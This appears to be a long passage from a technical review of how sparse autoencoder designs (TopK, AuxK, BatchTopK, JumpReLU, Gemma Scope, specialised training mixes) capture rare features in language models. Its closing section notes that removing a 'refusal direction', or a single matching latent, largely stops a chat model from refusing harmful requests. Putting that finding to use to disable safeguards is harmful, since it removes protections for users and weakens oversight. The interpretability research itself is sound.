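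Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally did better, and TopK dictionaries generally beat ReLU ones. Raising k helped at first and then hurt. The dictionaries tested for GPT-4 had about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents, and their scores improved during training even though training never used the labels.

Most of these concepts are common, and the results don't show how the score depends on frequency. A latent that TopK rarely or never selects could also score well, because the test uses pre-activations, which the encoder computes for every latent before TopK selects any. The researchers call the test noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

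In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents for the tested concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. By then, even a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have appeared about 1,000 times, and most of the tested concepts would have appeared far more often. If common concepts take this long in a very large dictionary, rare ones could take much longer. The team didn't have enough compute to train this dictionary until its loss levelled off.

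Gao and colleagues could train smaller GPT-4 dictionaries that far, and the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where n is the number of latents. Going from 1 million latents to 16 million would then take about six times as many tokens. Under the Claude threshold, the rarest concepts the larger dictionary covers would be 16 times rarer, so each would appear about 2.6 times less often during training. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing more slowly than the number of latents indefinitely, because each latent would eventually get almost no training signal.

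### Do revived latents learn rare features?

AuxK could favour rare features because the live latents have already removed most of the common ones from the residual. But it averages over tokens, so frequency still matters. Suppose one feature appears on one token in 1,000 and another on one in a million, both with strength 2. If neither has a latent, the common one contributes 1,000 times as much to the average squared error. If a live latent reconstructs most of the common feature and leaves a strength of only 0.5 in the residual, the ratio falls to about 62. A dead latent would still reduce the loss far more by reconstructing what remains of the common feature than by reconstructing the rare one.

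The way Gao and colleagues normalise the AuxK error probably works against rare features. They divide each token's error by the squared length of its residual, because the size of the residual changes during training. This gives less weight to tokens with large residuals, including those where a strong feature has no latent. If everything else in the residual has a squared length of 1, the ratio in the example rises from 62 to 250. Resampling, by contrast, favoured tokens with a high loss.

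The number of dead latents that AuxK uses also matters. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, so 512 dead latents can together reconstruct much of a residual even if none of them matches a missing feature. Once a latent starts to fire, AuxK stops training it, and it gets a gradient only when it is among the top k.

Like Ghost Grads, AuxK may disturb good latents for very rare concepts. It would treat a latent that fires on one token in 15 million as dead about half the time. Gao and colleagues say that a firing frequency of about 10⁻⁷ is in some sense the minimum for their dictionaries, though the small value of α may allow latents to go lower. They found no second group of very rare latents like the one Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023, but they measured frequencies on only 15 million tokens, too few to conclude much about latents this rare.

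There is little direct evidence on what revived latents learn. Gao and colleagues didn't report which latents AuxK revived or what those latents later fired on. Naihin and Stambler's results suggest that a latent can be alive without being useful. With AuxK on, 64,450 of the 65,536 latents in their standard Qwen dictionary were alive, but only 8,661 had a close match in the dictionary that scored mostly by direction. The other 55,789 did 86% of their firing on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, and added almost nothing to accuracy on labelled concepts.

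Naihin and Stambler conclude that these latents mostly detect length. That conclusion may be too strong, because two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents anyway, and the latents of both dictionaries were about equally easy for a language model to interpret. The eight tests also covered broad categories, so a latent for a rare name would have added nothing to the score.

Tropical cyclones are a rare concept that did get a latent. They cover about one in 10,000 points on the global grid of GraphCast, the weather model. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, MacMillan and Ouellette found one that follows individual storms, including Hurricane Ida. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.48. The best single entry of the activation vector scored 0.01. Increasing the latent's activation made the predicted hurricanes stronger.

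The frequency of cyclones is below 1/4,096, so by the Claude threshold this latent was unlikely. The dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 latents should have made it more likely, but they had poorer matches. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that these larger dictionaries split cyclones by region. Cyclones may produce an unusually strong signal, which would compensate for their rarity in the loss. MacMillan and Ouellette don't say whether the latent was ever dead, so the example shows that TopK with AuxK can capture a fairly rare concept, but not that AuxK was responsible.

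### Sharing the budget across a batch

Gao and colleagues list the fixed k as a limitation, because some tokens probably need more latents than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) addressed this by applying the limit to a whole training batch instead of to each token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, whichever tokens they come from.

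Suppose k is 32 and a batch has two tokens, one with 50 active features and the other with 14. TopK would leave out 18 features on the first token and fill 18 places on the second with latents that don't help the reconstruction. BatchTopK shares 64 places across both tokens, which is enough for all the features. The latent for a rare feature that ranked 40th on the first token now fires and gets a gradient.

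*Priors in Time* (2025) shows mathematically that TopK acts as if each token had its own sparsity coefficient λ in the earlier loss, while BatchTopK acts as if the whole batch shared one. BatchTopK therefore selects a feature by its strength relative to everything else in the batch, rather than by its rank on its own token. This helps rare features on tokens where many features are strongly active. A weak rare feature on a token with little other activity may do worse, since TopK might have kept it where BatchTopK keeps a feature on another token instead.

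Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of active latents. They didn't test whether it found more rare features. Tokens with more active latents don't necessarily have more features. In Naihin and Stambler's Qwen dictionary, k was 80, but an average of 328 latents fired on the tokens where the direction-based dictionary found something that the standard one missed. Many of those latents seem to respond to length.

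BatchTopK also needs a different rule after training, because whether a latent fires on one token shouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches, and use the average as a fixed threshold for all latents.

Some later work estimates a separate threshold for each latent, which can put rare ones at a disadvantage. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of a model from its input. It sets each threshold by averaging the latent's smallest surviving activation over the batches in which it fired. A rare latent fires in few batches, often in bursts, so the average comes from the batches where it was most active and the threshold ends up too high. On Qwen3-8B, the average number of active latents fell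 from 360 during training to 289 afterwards. Only about 3% of latents were dead in training, but Zhuo and colleagues say that the bias is worst for rare latents. A latent can therefore learn a rare feature and still miss many of its occurrences after training.

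## Gemma 2: JumpReLU and learned thresholds

The JumpReLU activation rule learns each latent's threshold during training, so researchers don't have to estimate it afterwards. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead*. At the same L0, their JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones, and often slightly better. Google DeepMind then used the method to train hundreds of public dictionaries.

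### A separate threshold for each latent

If $z_i$ is a latent's pre-activation and $\theta_i$ is its threshold, which is always positive, the latent's firing strength is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ReLU, the overlap between features causes many weak, mistaken firings. A lower encoder bias would prevent many of them, but it would also weaken every correct firing. JumpReLU removes the weak firings and leaves the strong ones unchanged. In principle this should help rare latents most, since they have few correct firings and the same number of mistakes would make up a larger share of their total.

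The loss penalises the number of latents that fire, written $\|f(x)\|_0$:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \, \|f(x)\|_0$$

Each firing costs λ, however strong it is, so a latent has no reason to fire below full strength. Suppose a feature of strength a appears on a share p of tokens, at right angles to everything else. A matching latent removes a² from the squared error each time it fires and adds λ to the penalty. Its average gain is

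$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda)$$

Firing lowers the loss only if the feature is strong enough, and the feature's frequency determines how much this affects the average loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1. On that scale, one group of the public dictionaries has a λ of 0.0006, so a feature needs a strength above 0.024, or about 2.4% of a typical vector's length.

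| Strength | Appears on | Gain per firing | Average gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | One token in 10 | −0.0002 | −0.00002 |
| 0.03 | One token in 100 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| 0.2 | One token in a million | 0.0394 | 0.00000004 |

The best dictionary would never fire a latent for the first feature, even though that feature is very common. Each firing for the rare feature reduces the loss about 130 times as much as a firing for the second feature, but the second feature lowers the average loss about 76 times as much as the rare one because it occurs far more often. As with the other losses, the best dictionary includes the rare feature if it has a spare latent. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU doesn't require the rare feature's latent to outrank others on the same token.

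### How training moves a threshold

On any one batch, moving a threshold by a tiny amount almost never changes which latents fire, so the ordinary gradient is zero. But the expected loss over all tokens does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; z_i = \theta_i \,\big] - \lambda \Big)\, \rho_i(\theta_i)$$

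Here $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. The expression in large brackets compares how much firing reduces the reconstruction error on a token right at the threshold with the sparsity penalty for firing.

For the right-angle feature, the bracket equals θ² − λ if a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half firing. Training lowers the threshold when this is positive and raises it when it is negative, so the threshold settles at √λ. The feature's frequency doesn't affect this value, but it does affect how quickly the threshold reaches it, because the density is proportional to p.

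The method estimates the slope from a batch using only tokens whose pre-activation falls in a window of width ε = 0.001 centered on the threshold. A token outside this window has no effect on the threshold, even if the latent fires strongly on it.

Overlap between features raises the learned threshold. It can bring a latent to its threshold θ on a token that doesn't contain the latent's feature. Firing there adds θ² to the error instead of removing it, so these tokens push the threshold up. If the feature is rare, tokens without it outnumber tokens with it near the threshold until the threshold is quite high.

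The table gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, so an unrelated vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.017 along a latent's direction. The calculation uses a normal distribution for this interference, a uniform distribution between 0 and 0.2 for the feature's strength, and a λ of 0.0006. The last column counts the feature's own occurrences inside the window over 8 billion training tokens.

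| Feature appears on | Threshold settles at | Occurrences below the threshold | Occurrences in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 100 | 0.060 | 30% | 400,000 |
| One token in 10,000 | 0.078 | 39% | 4,000 |
| One token in a million | 0.093 | 47% | 40 |

Without interference, all three thresholds would settle at 0.024. The latent for the rarest feature misses nearly half of the feature's occurrences, but these are the weakest and account for only about 10% of its total squared strength. Real interference isn't random, and training can adjust the encoder to avoid the worst of it, so the exact values mean little. But the calculation suggests that weak features are at a greater disadvantage if they are also rare.

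A rare latent's threshold can also overshoot. Almost no mistaken firings then occur near the threshold, and only the feature's own occurrences can bring it back down. For a one-in-a-million feature, that leaves about 40 useful tokens in a run of nearly 2 million batches.

The optimiser, Adam, partly compensates for this. It divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient that follows a long gap produces a step about 32 times the usual size. But with the settings in *Jumping Ahead*, such a step changes the threshold by only about 0.2%, and 40 of them would lower it by less than 10%. *Jumping Ahead* didn't test rare features separately, so it isn't known whether real thresholds get stuck in this way.

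### Dead and very frequent latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same team. A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, one for whether it fires and one for how strongly. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, using activations from one of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. The team then counted how often each latent fired over about 10 million tokens.

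| | JumpReLU | TopK | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revival method | None | AuxK | Resampling, with the original loss |
| Dead latents | Few | Few | Around 40% in the middle layer studied |
| Latents active on over 10% of tokens | More than Gated | As many as JumpReLU, or more | Fewest |

The team counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million, which in this sample means at most once. By that test, JumpReLU kept nearly all of its latents alive without AuxK or resampling. A Gated variant whose sparsity penalty included the length of the decoder directions didn't need resampling either. Anthropic had suspected in April 2024 that including this length in its own penalty kept latents alive. The Gated result supports that, although the variant's loss also differed in one other way.

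These counts don't show which features the living latents represent. Human raters and a language model found JumpReLU latents about as easy to interpret as the others, but those ratings may be weak evidence about the rarest latents. In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that the team's earlier interpretability studies excluded latents below a frequency cutoff because there was too little data on them.

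Very frequent latents are a separate problem. Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents (fewer than 79 of 131,072) fired on more than 10% of tokens, so they could hardly leave too few latents for rare features. They account for a noticeable part of the L0, since 79 latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens add about 8 to it. A TopK dictionary fixes the number of latents active on each token, so these latents would displace others. JumpReLU has no fixed number, but researchers who want a particular L0 might raise λ to offset the frequent latents, which would exclude more weak features.

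Smith and colleagues trace the frequent latents to the L0 penalty, which depends only on the average firing frequency. If 100 latents each fire on 1% of tokens, they incur the same penalty as one latent that fires on 90.1% and 99 that fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the frequency of latent i, the new penalty is proportional to

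$$\sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens incurs four times the ordinary penalty. For a latent that fires on one token in a million, the increase is 0.001%.

In new dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at a given L0. The rest of the frequency distribution didn't change shape, so removing frequent latents didn't noticeably increase the number of rare ones.

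Smith and colleagues point out that a simpler penalty, using only the squared frequencies, would be too weak on latents that seldom fire. Extra firings would barely increase the penalty, so such a latent could fire on many tokens where it helps only slightly. The resulting dictionary would have few very frequent latents and few very rare ones.

Removing the frequent latents may also be a mistake. Smith and colleagues found that latents that fired more often tended to be harder to interpret, but they say some of the frequent ones may represent directions nobody has understood yet. The penalty may also split one frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. A latent's activation can't be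 negative, so a direction with both positive and negative values needs two latents. SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different frequent latents, but these covered the same subspace, which suggests that they reflect something in the model.

### Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs of the same name. The set has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity count separately. The SAEs cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third.

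The training loss contains only the squared error and the L0 penalty, with no auxiliary term, and the published procedure doesn't include resampling. Three choices also used in earlier dictionaries probably help prevent dead latents: tied initialisation, a λ that rises from zero over the first 10,000 steps, and subtracting the decoder's bias vector before encoding.

The dictionaries vary widely in size, and the larger ones generally had more training text, but not proportionally more. The last column of the table shows how many times a concept would appear in training if its frequency were one over the number of latents.

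| Latents | Training tokens | Average latent fires on (L0 of 50) | Appearances at 1 ÷ latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | One token in 328 | 244,000 |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | One token in 1,311 | 122,000 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | One token in 2,621 | 61,000 |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | One token in 10,486 | 15,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | – | 15,000 |

By the same calculation, a concept at the threshold of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary would appear about 2,700 times. If the Claude threshold applied to Gemma Scope, a lack of examples would therefore be a less likely reason for missing a concept near that threshold. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are public, so other researchers could check this by repeating the name count on them.

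Lieberum and colleagues didn't report how many latents were dead at each dictionary size. *Jumping Ahead* reports few dead latents with nearly the same settings, but its dictionaries had 131,000 latents, and the result may not hold for dictionaries eight times as large. Michaud and colleagues found some dead latents in the dictionary of about 262,000 when they looked for near-duplicates.

Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies for six dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Most latents fired less often in the larger dictionaries, but a small group fired very frequently at every size. All six dictionaries had an L0 of about 50, so the average frequency had to fall about 32-fold when the number of latents rose 32-fold. It would have fallen just as much if every new latent had been a finer version of an old one, so the shift doesn't show that the added latents represent rarer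 features. Lieberum and colleagues think that some latents in larger dictionaries may represent common combinations of features.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, including some from Gemma Scope. The scores of existing designs also largely levelled off as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. But one of the two tests measures how well latents identify labelled concepts, so new latents for rare, unlabelled concepts wouldn't have raised that score.

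Gemma Scope also gives some indirect evidence on rare text. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the models' activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token. Predictions worsened more on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, than on any other type of text they tried. They suggest this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. The result is consistent with the SAEs lacking latents for features of other languages, but the team didn't look for such latents, and the difference may instead arise because formulaic text, such as mathematics exercises, is easier to reconstruct.

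### Anthropic's changes to the recipe

Like a ReLU latent, a JumpReLU latent gets no gradient for its encoder or decoder on tokens where it doesn't fire. If its pre-activations also stay outside the window, its threshold doesn't move either. The January 2025 setup from Anthropic deals with this partly by changing the JumpReLU loss. Its penalty on latents that don't fire has the form

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\, \|d_i\|$$

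Taken literally, this formula could lower a silent latent's threshold or shorten its decoder direction, but it couldn't change the latent's encoder, because $f_i$ is zero when the latent is silent. Anthropic calls the term the "pre-act loss", so $f_i$ here probably means the pre-activation $z_i$. If so, the penalty also raises the pre-activation until it reaches the threshold. The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003, because the penalty applies on almost every token, while the sparsity penalty applies only when the latent fires.

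Anthropic's window around the threshold is also about 33 times as wide as Google DeepMind's, relative to the length of the activation vectors. Anthropic sets ε to 2 and scales the activations so that a vector with 3,584 entries would have an average length of about 60. In the earlier example, the rarest feature would have about 1,300 occurrences in the window instead of 40. A wider window makes the estimate of the slope less noisy but less accurate, because it includes tokens further from the threshold.

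Anthropic also replaces the L0 penalty with a smooth approximation:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i \|d_i\|)$$

If the decoder direction has length 1, this penalty is 0.38 λ_S for a latent firing at strength 0.1, 0.96 λ_S at 0.5 and almost exactly λ_S at 1 or above. Strong firings therefore all get about the same penalty, as with L0, but weak firings also get a gradient that pushes them toward zero. In Google DeepMind's version, the gradient of the sparsity penalty updates only the thresholds, whereas in Anthropic's it updates all of the SAE's parameters.

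The team makes no claim about rare features and says it didn't test all of its choices extensively. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends the method to people who have given up on training JumpReLU dictionaries, and notes that Anthropic published no benchmarks or theoretical justification for the changes.

### Four designs compared on labelled photographs

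Experiments with human labels can test more directly whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the study with bird photographs, compared JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The SAEs used image representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

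The study matched each labelled attribute with up to three latents and scored how well their firings agreed with the labels. It then subtracted the score of an untrained SAE and compared the averages over all attributes. For a second test, an image generator edited photographs to produce pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast. The matched latents should switch on when the edit adds their attribute and off when it removes it.

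| Design | Agreement with labels | Response to edited bird images |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Dipped at 256 latents, then rose up to 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| TopK | Highest at 2,048 | Highest at a small size, then fell sharply |
| BatchTopK | Highest at 512 | Similar pattern to agreement |
| Matryoshka | Highest at 256 | Similar pattern to agreement |

JumpReLU therefore held up better than TopK as the dictionaries grew. But when the study allowed only one latent per attribute, JumpReLU's agreement with the labels fell slowly as dictionary size increased, and its response to edited images declined beyond 512 latents. Larger JumpReLU dictionaries seem to have represented attributes more with groups of latents than with dedicated ones. On everyday scenes with labelled objects, JumpReLU's response to edits declined only at 4,096 latents, a larger size than for TopK and BatchTopK.

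Unlike the training loss, the average agreement gives rare and common attributes equal weight, but because it combines them all, it doesn't show whether the rare ones did worse. The clearest evidence on rarity is still the missing latent for purple underparts.

The study's explanation, a lack of examples, is plausible for a dataset of only about 12,000 photographs. But this is a single case, and CLIP may not represent the attribute clearly enough for any SAE to find it. The study also includes a linear classifier for each attribute, trained on CLIP's representations, as an upper limit for the SAEs. If the classifier for purple underparts worked well on new photographs, CLIP would contain the information, and the SAE's dictionary would be the more likely cause of the failure.

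## Specialised dictionaries: giving rare concepts more weight in training

The bird study may have found no latent for purple underparts because it had too few photographs of them. Adding more and retraining would test this directly. Several teams have done the equivalent with language models, leaving the model unchanged and altering either the text used to train the dictionary or how much each token counted in the loss. In the Claude study, a rare element was rare in both the model's training data and the dictionary's. These experiments change only the dictionary's training, so the model's own training can't explain the differences in results.

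### What a different mix does to frequencies

Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a general collection, and one medical term occurs once in 10 million tokens of the collection, always in the medical text. The table shows what happens to this term, and to an equally rare non-medical one, as researchers add more medical text.

| Medical text in the mix | Medical term occurs once in | Non-medical term occurs once in |
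|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| 10% | 1 million | 11 million |
| 50% | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 90% | 111,000 | 99 million |
| 100% | 100,000 | never |

By the Claude threshold, a dictionary trained on the original mix would need about 10 million alive latents to include the medical term, while one trained only on medical text would need 100,000. Raising medical text to 10% of the mix makes the term ten times more frequent and everything else only slightly less frequent. But the Claude study didn't vary the mix, so its threshold may not apply to text that differs from what the model was trained on.

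### Searching for text about a subject

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, take a general SAE and continue training it on text from one domain. They start with a small sample of the domain, called the seed, and search a general collection for similar text. They compared three ways of searching:

- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, and gives more credit for uncommon words.
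- Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then picks the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the seed's.
- TracIn computes the gradient of the SAE's loss on each candidate and takes its dot product with the gradient on the seed. If the result is large and positive, training on the candidate should also lower the loss on the seed. Muhamed and colleagues used TracIn only to re-rank the best 1% of documents from one of the other methods.

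For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers, and the search expanded it to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and was originally trained on OpenWebText too, using activations from Gemma-2B, a Google model from the generation before Gemma 2. As a control, the researchers continued training the same dictionary on unselected text from OpenWebText.

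They then replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted physics text. At the same L0, every selection method beat the control. Dense retrieval beat BM25, which did much worse on physics questions written in a different format from the seed. Re-ranking with TracIn improved dense retrieval slightly. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results.

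Better predictions could come entirely from common physics terms, so Muhamed and colleagues also looked at rare ones. They found the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction makes the model most likely to predict, and counted a token as represented if it was on at least one latent's list. The dictionary trained on selected text represented a much higher proportion of the rare tokens in physics papers than the control did, and many of these were physics terms. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that new rare concepts appeared, but it is still a proxy, because a token can be on a latent's list even if the latent doesn't fire specifically for the token's concept.

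All of these tests used text from the chosen domain, so they don't show what the dictionary lost elsewhere.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a specialised dictionary is more useful in practice. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers then deleted the latents that contributed most to detecting gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

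The general dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and covered several parts of every layer. To specialise them, the researchers used five biographies as a seed to retrieve 8 million tokens, then trained the dictionaries on these tokens once. They also tried cutting each dictionary down to its first 4,096 latents before specialising it. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

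| Dictionary | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | – |
| General, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 latents | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

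Specialising the full dictionaries raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 points, but the difference was only half a point when the researchers retrained the classifier after deleting the latents. The evidence for specialising is stronger with small dictionaries. Specialised dictionaries with 4,096 latents, trained on the right text, did slightly better than general dictionaries eight times their size, while small general dictionaries still did poorly after the classifier was retrained.

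I think this is weak evidence about rare concepts, because "he" and "she" are among the most common words in English. It does suggest that changing the training text can make up for having too few latents.

### The tilted loss

Even within physics, some concepts are much rarer than others, and ordinary training still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a different way of combining the losses of the N inputs in a batch. If $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on input i, the tilted loss is

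$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual inputs, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Suppose 0.1% of inputs contain a feature that has no latent, and the loss is 2 on those inputs and 1 on the rest. With t = 5, each rare input gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. The rare inputs then have a combined weight of 0.001 × 148 = 0.148, compared with 0.999 for the others, so they make up about 13% of the total. The table gives this share for other values of t, and for a feature that appears on one input in a million.

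| t | Feature on 0.1% of inputs | Feature on one input in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% |

In training, the formula weighs inputs only against others in the same batch, whereas the table's figures treat all the inputs as one batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens, as in the physics experiment, a one-in-a-million feature is missing from 99.6% of batches. Even if it received all the weight whenever it appeared, its average share would be only about 0.4%, though that is still about 4,000 times its ordinary share.

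The tilt also raises the weight of other inputs that are hard to reconstruct. Suppose one input in 10,000 is garbled text with a loss of 4 that no latent could lower. With t at 5, the garbled inputs would receive 99.6% of the weight, and the share for the feature on 0.1% of inputs would fall to about 0.05%, half its share in an ordinary average. The tilted loss therefore needs clean data, or a way to exclude inputs that the dictionary can't learn from.

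Muhamed and colleagues set t to extreme values, 500 and a billion, which put nearly all the weight on the inputs with the highest loss in each batch. They first trained SAEs from scratch on a tiny model that writes children's stories. Tilting lowered the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. The SAEs had only 64 latents, 16 of which fired on each token, so they were much smaller and less sparse than SAEs used in practice.

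The latents also varied more in breadth, with some narrower than before and others much broader. One fired only on the word "an" when it introduced something new, while another fired on almost anything in a children's story.

When the researchers used the tilt to specialise the physics dictionary, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens it represented. This comparison scales each dictionary's total to 1, so it doesn't show whether the number of rare tokens went up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the latents also better predicted when they would fire. Prediction of physics text was about as good with the tilt as without it when L0 was between 85 and 100, but worse outside that range.

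Muhamed and colleagues say the tilt trades precision for recall, so latents respond to more of the rare concepts but give less control over each one. That could be useful for flagging unusual inputs. But a broad latent that covers several rare concepts isn't dedicated to any of them, so the tilt may lower the error on rare inputs without solving the problem that the Claude study measured.

### Oversampling a topic for Claude 3 Sonnet

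In September 2024, Anthropic described a simpler approach. Its researchers wanted latents specific to biological weapons but found few in the 34M dictionary from the Claude study. The most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training mix, more specific latents appeared, including one for modifying pathogens and one for dispersing viral particles.

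The model was still Claude 3 Sonnet, so it must already have represented these subjects in some form. The team presents this as a preliminary result and doesn't report the number of latents before and after, or whether the dictionary became worse on other text.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used latents to detect harmful prompts about biology. Oversampling biology text improved results on every synthetic test set but not on human-written prompts. Some of the new latents may therefore fit the style of the synthetic text as much as its subject.

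### Medical dictionaries for Gemma 2

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, with no general text. On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope did at the same L0. A linear function of the activations could also predict less of their remaining error, which suggests that they had missed fewer linear features.

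The medical latents that O'Neill and colleagues list include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. Most of the latents they list for Gemma Scope are general, such as those for "often", for forms of "get" and for the articles "a" and "an". Both lists are selections, so Gemma Scope could have a latent for mononucleosis that isn't on its list.

The interpretability scores also provide little evidence about the rarest latents. O'Neill and colleagues scored at most 1,000 latents, and only those with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens, or about one in every 196,000 tokens.

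These dictionaries also trained on only 49 million tokens. The largest has about a million latents, so a concept with a frequency of one over the number of latents would appear 47 times during training, compared with about 15,000 times for the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size. Specialising makes medical concepts more frequent, but a small collection may still contain too few examples of the rare ones. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but this claim goes well beyond their evidence. They also report no test on general text, where a dictionary trained only on medical questions would probably do badly.

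### Chat text and the refusal direction

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compares two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile, a general collection of text, and the other on a million conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers tested each dictionary on both kinds of text. The last column shows how much worse the model predicted the next token when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the layer's original activations.

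| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| General | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | General | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| General | General | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Of these studies, only this one measures how much worse a specialised dictionary performs on general text. The chat dictionary explained nearly 7 percentage points less of the variance there than the general dictionary, and its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than twice as much. It also needed more active latents per token.

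The chat dictionary gained a latent for refusing harmful requests. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely stops the model from refusing. The researchers therefore knew that the model had the feature before they looked for it in a dictionary.

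A single latent from the chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the general dictionary. The chat latent mostly fired at the end of harmful requests. The closest general latent was broader and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

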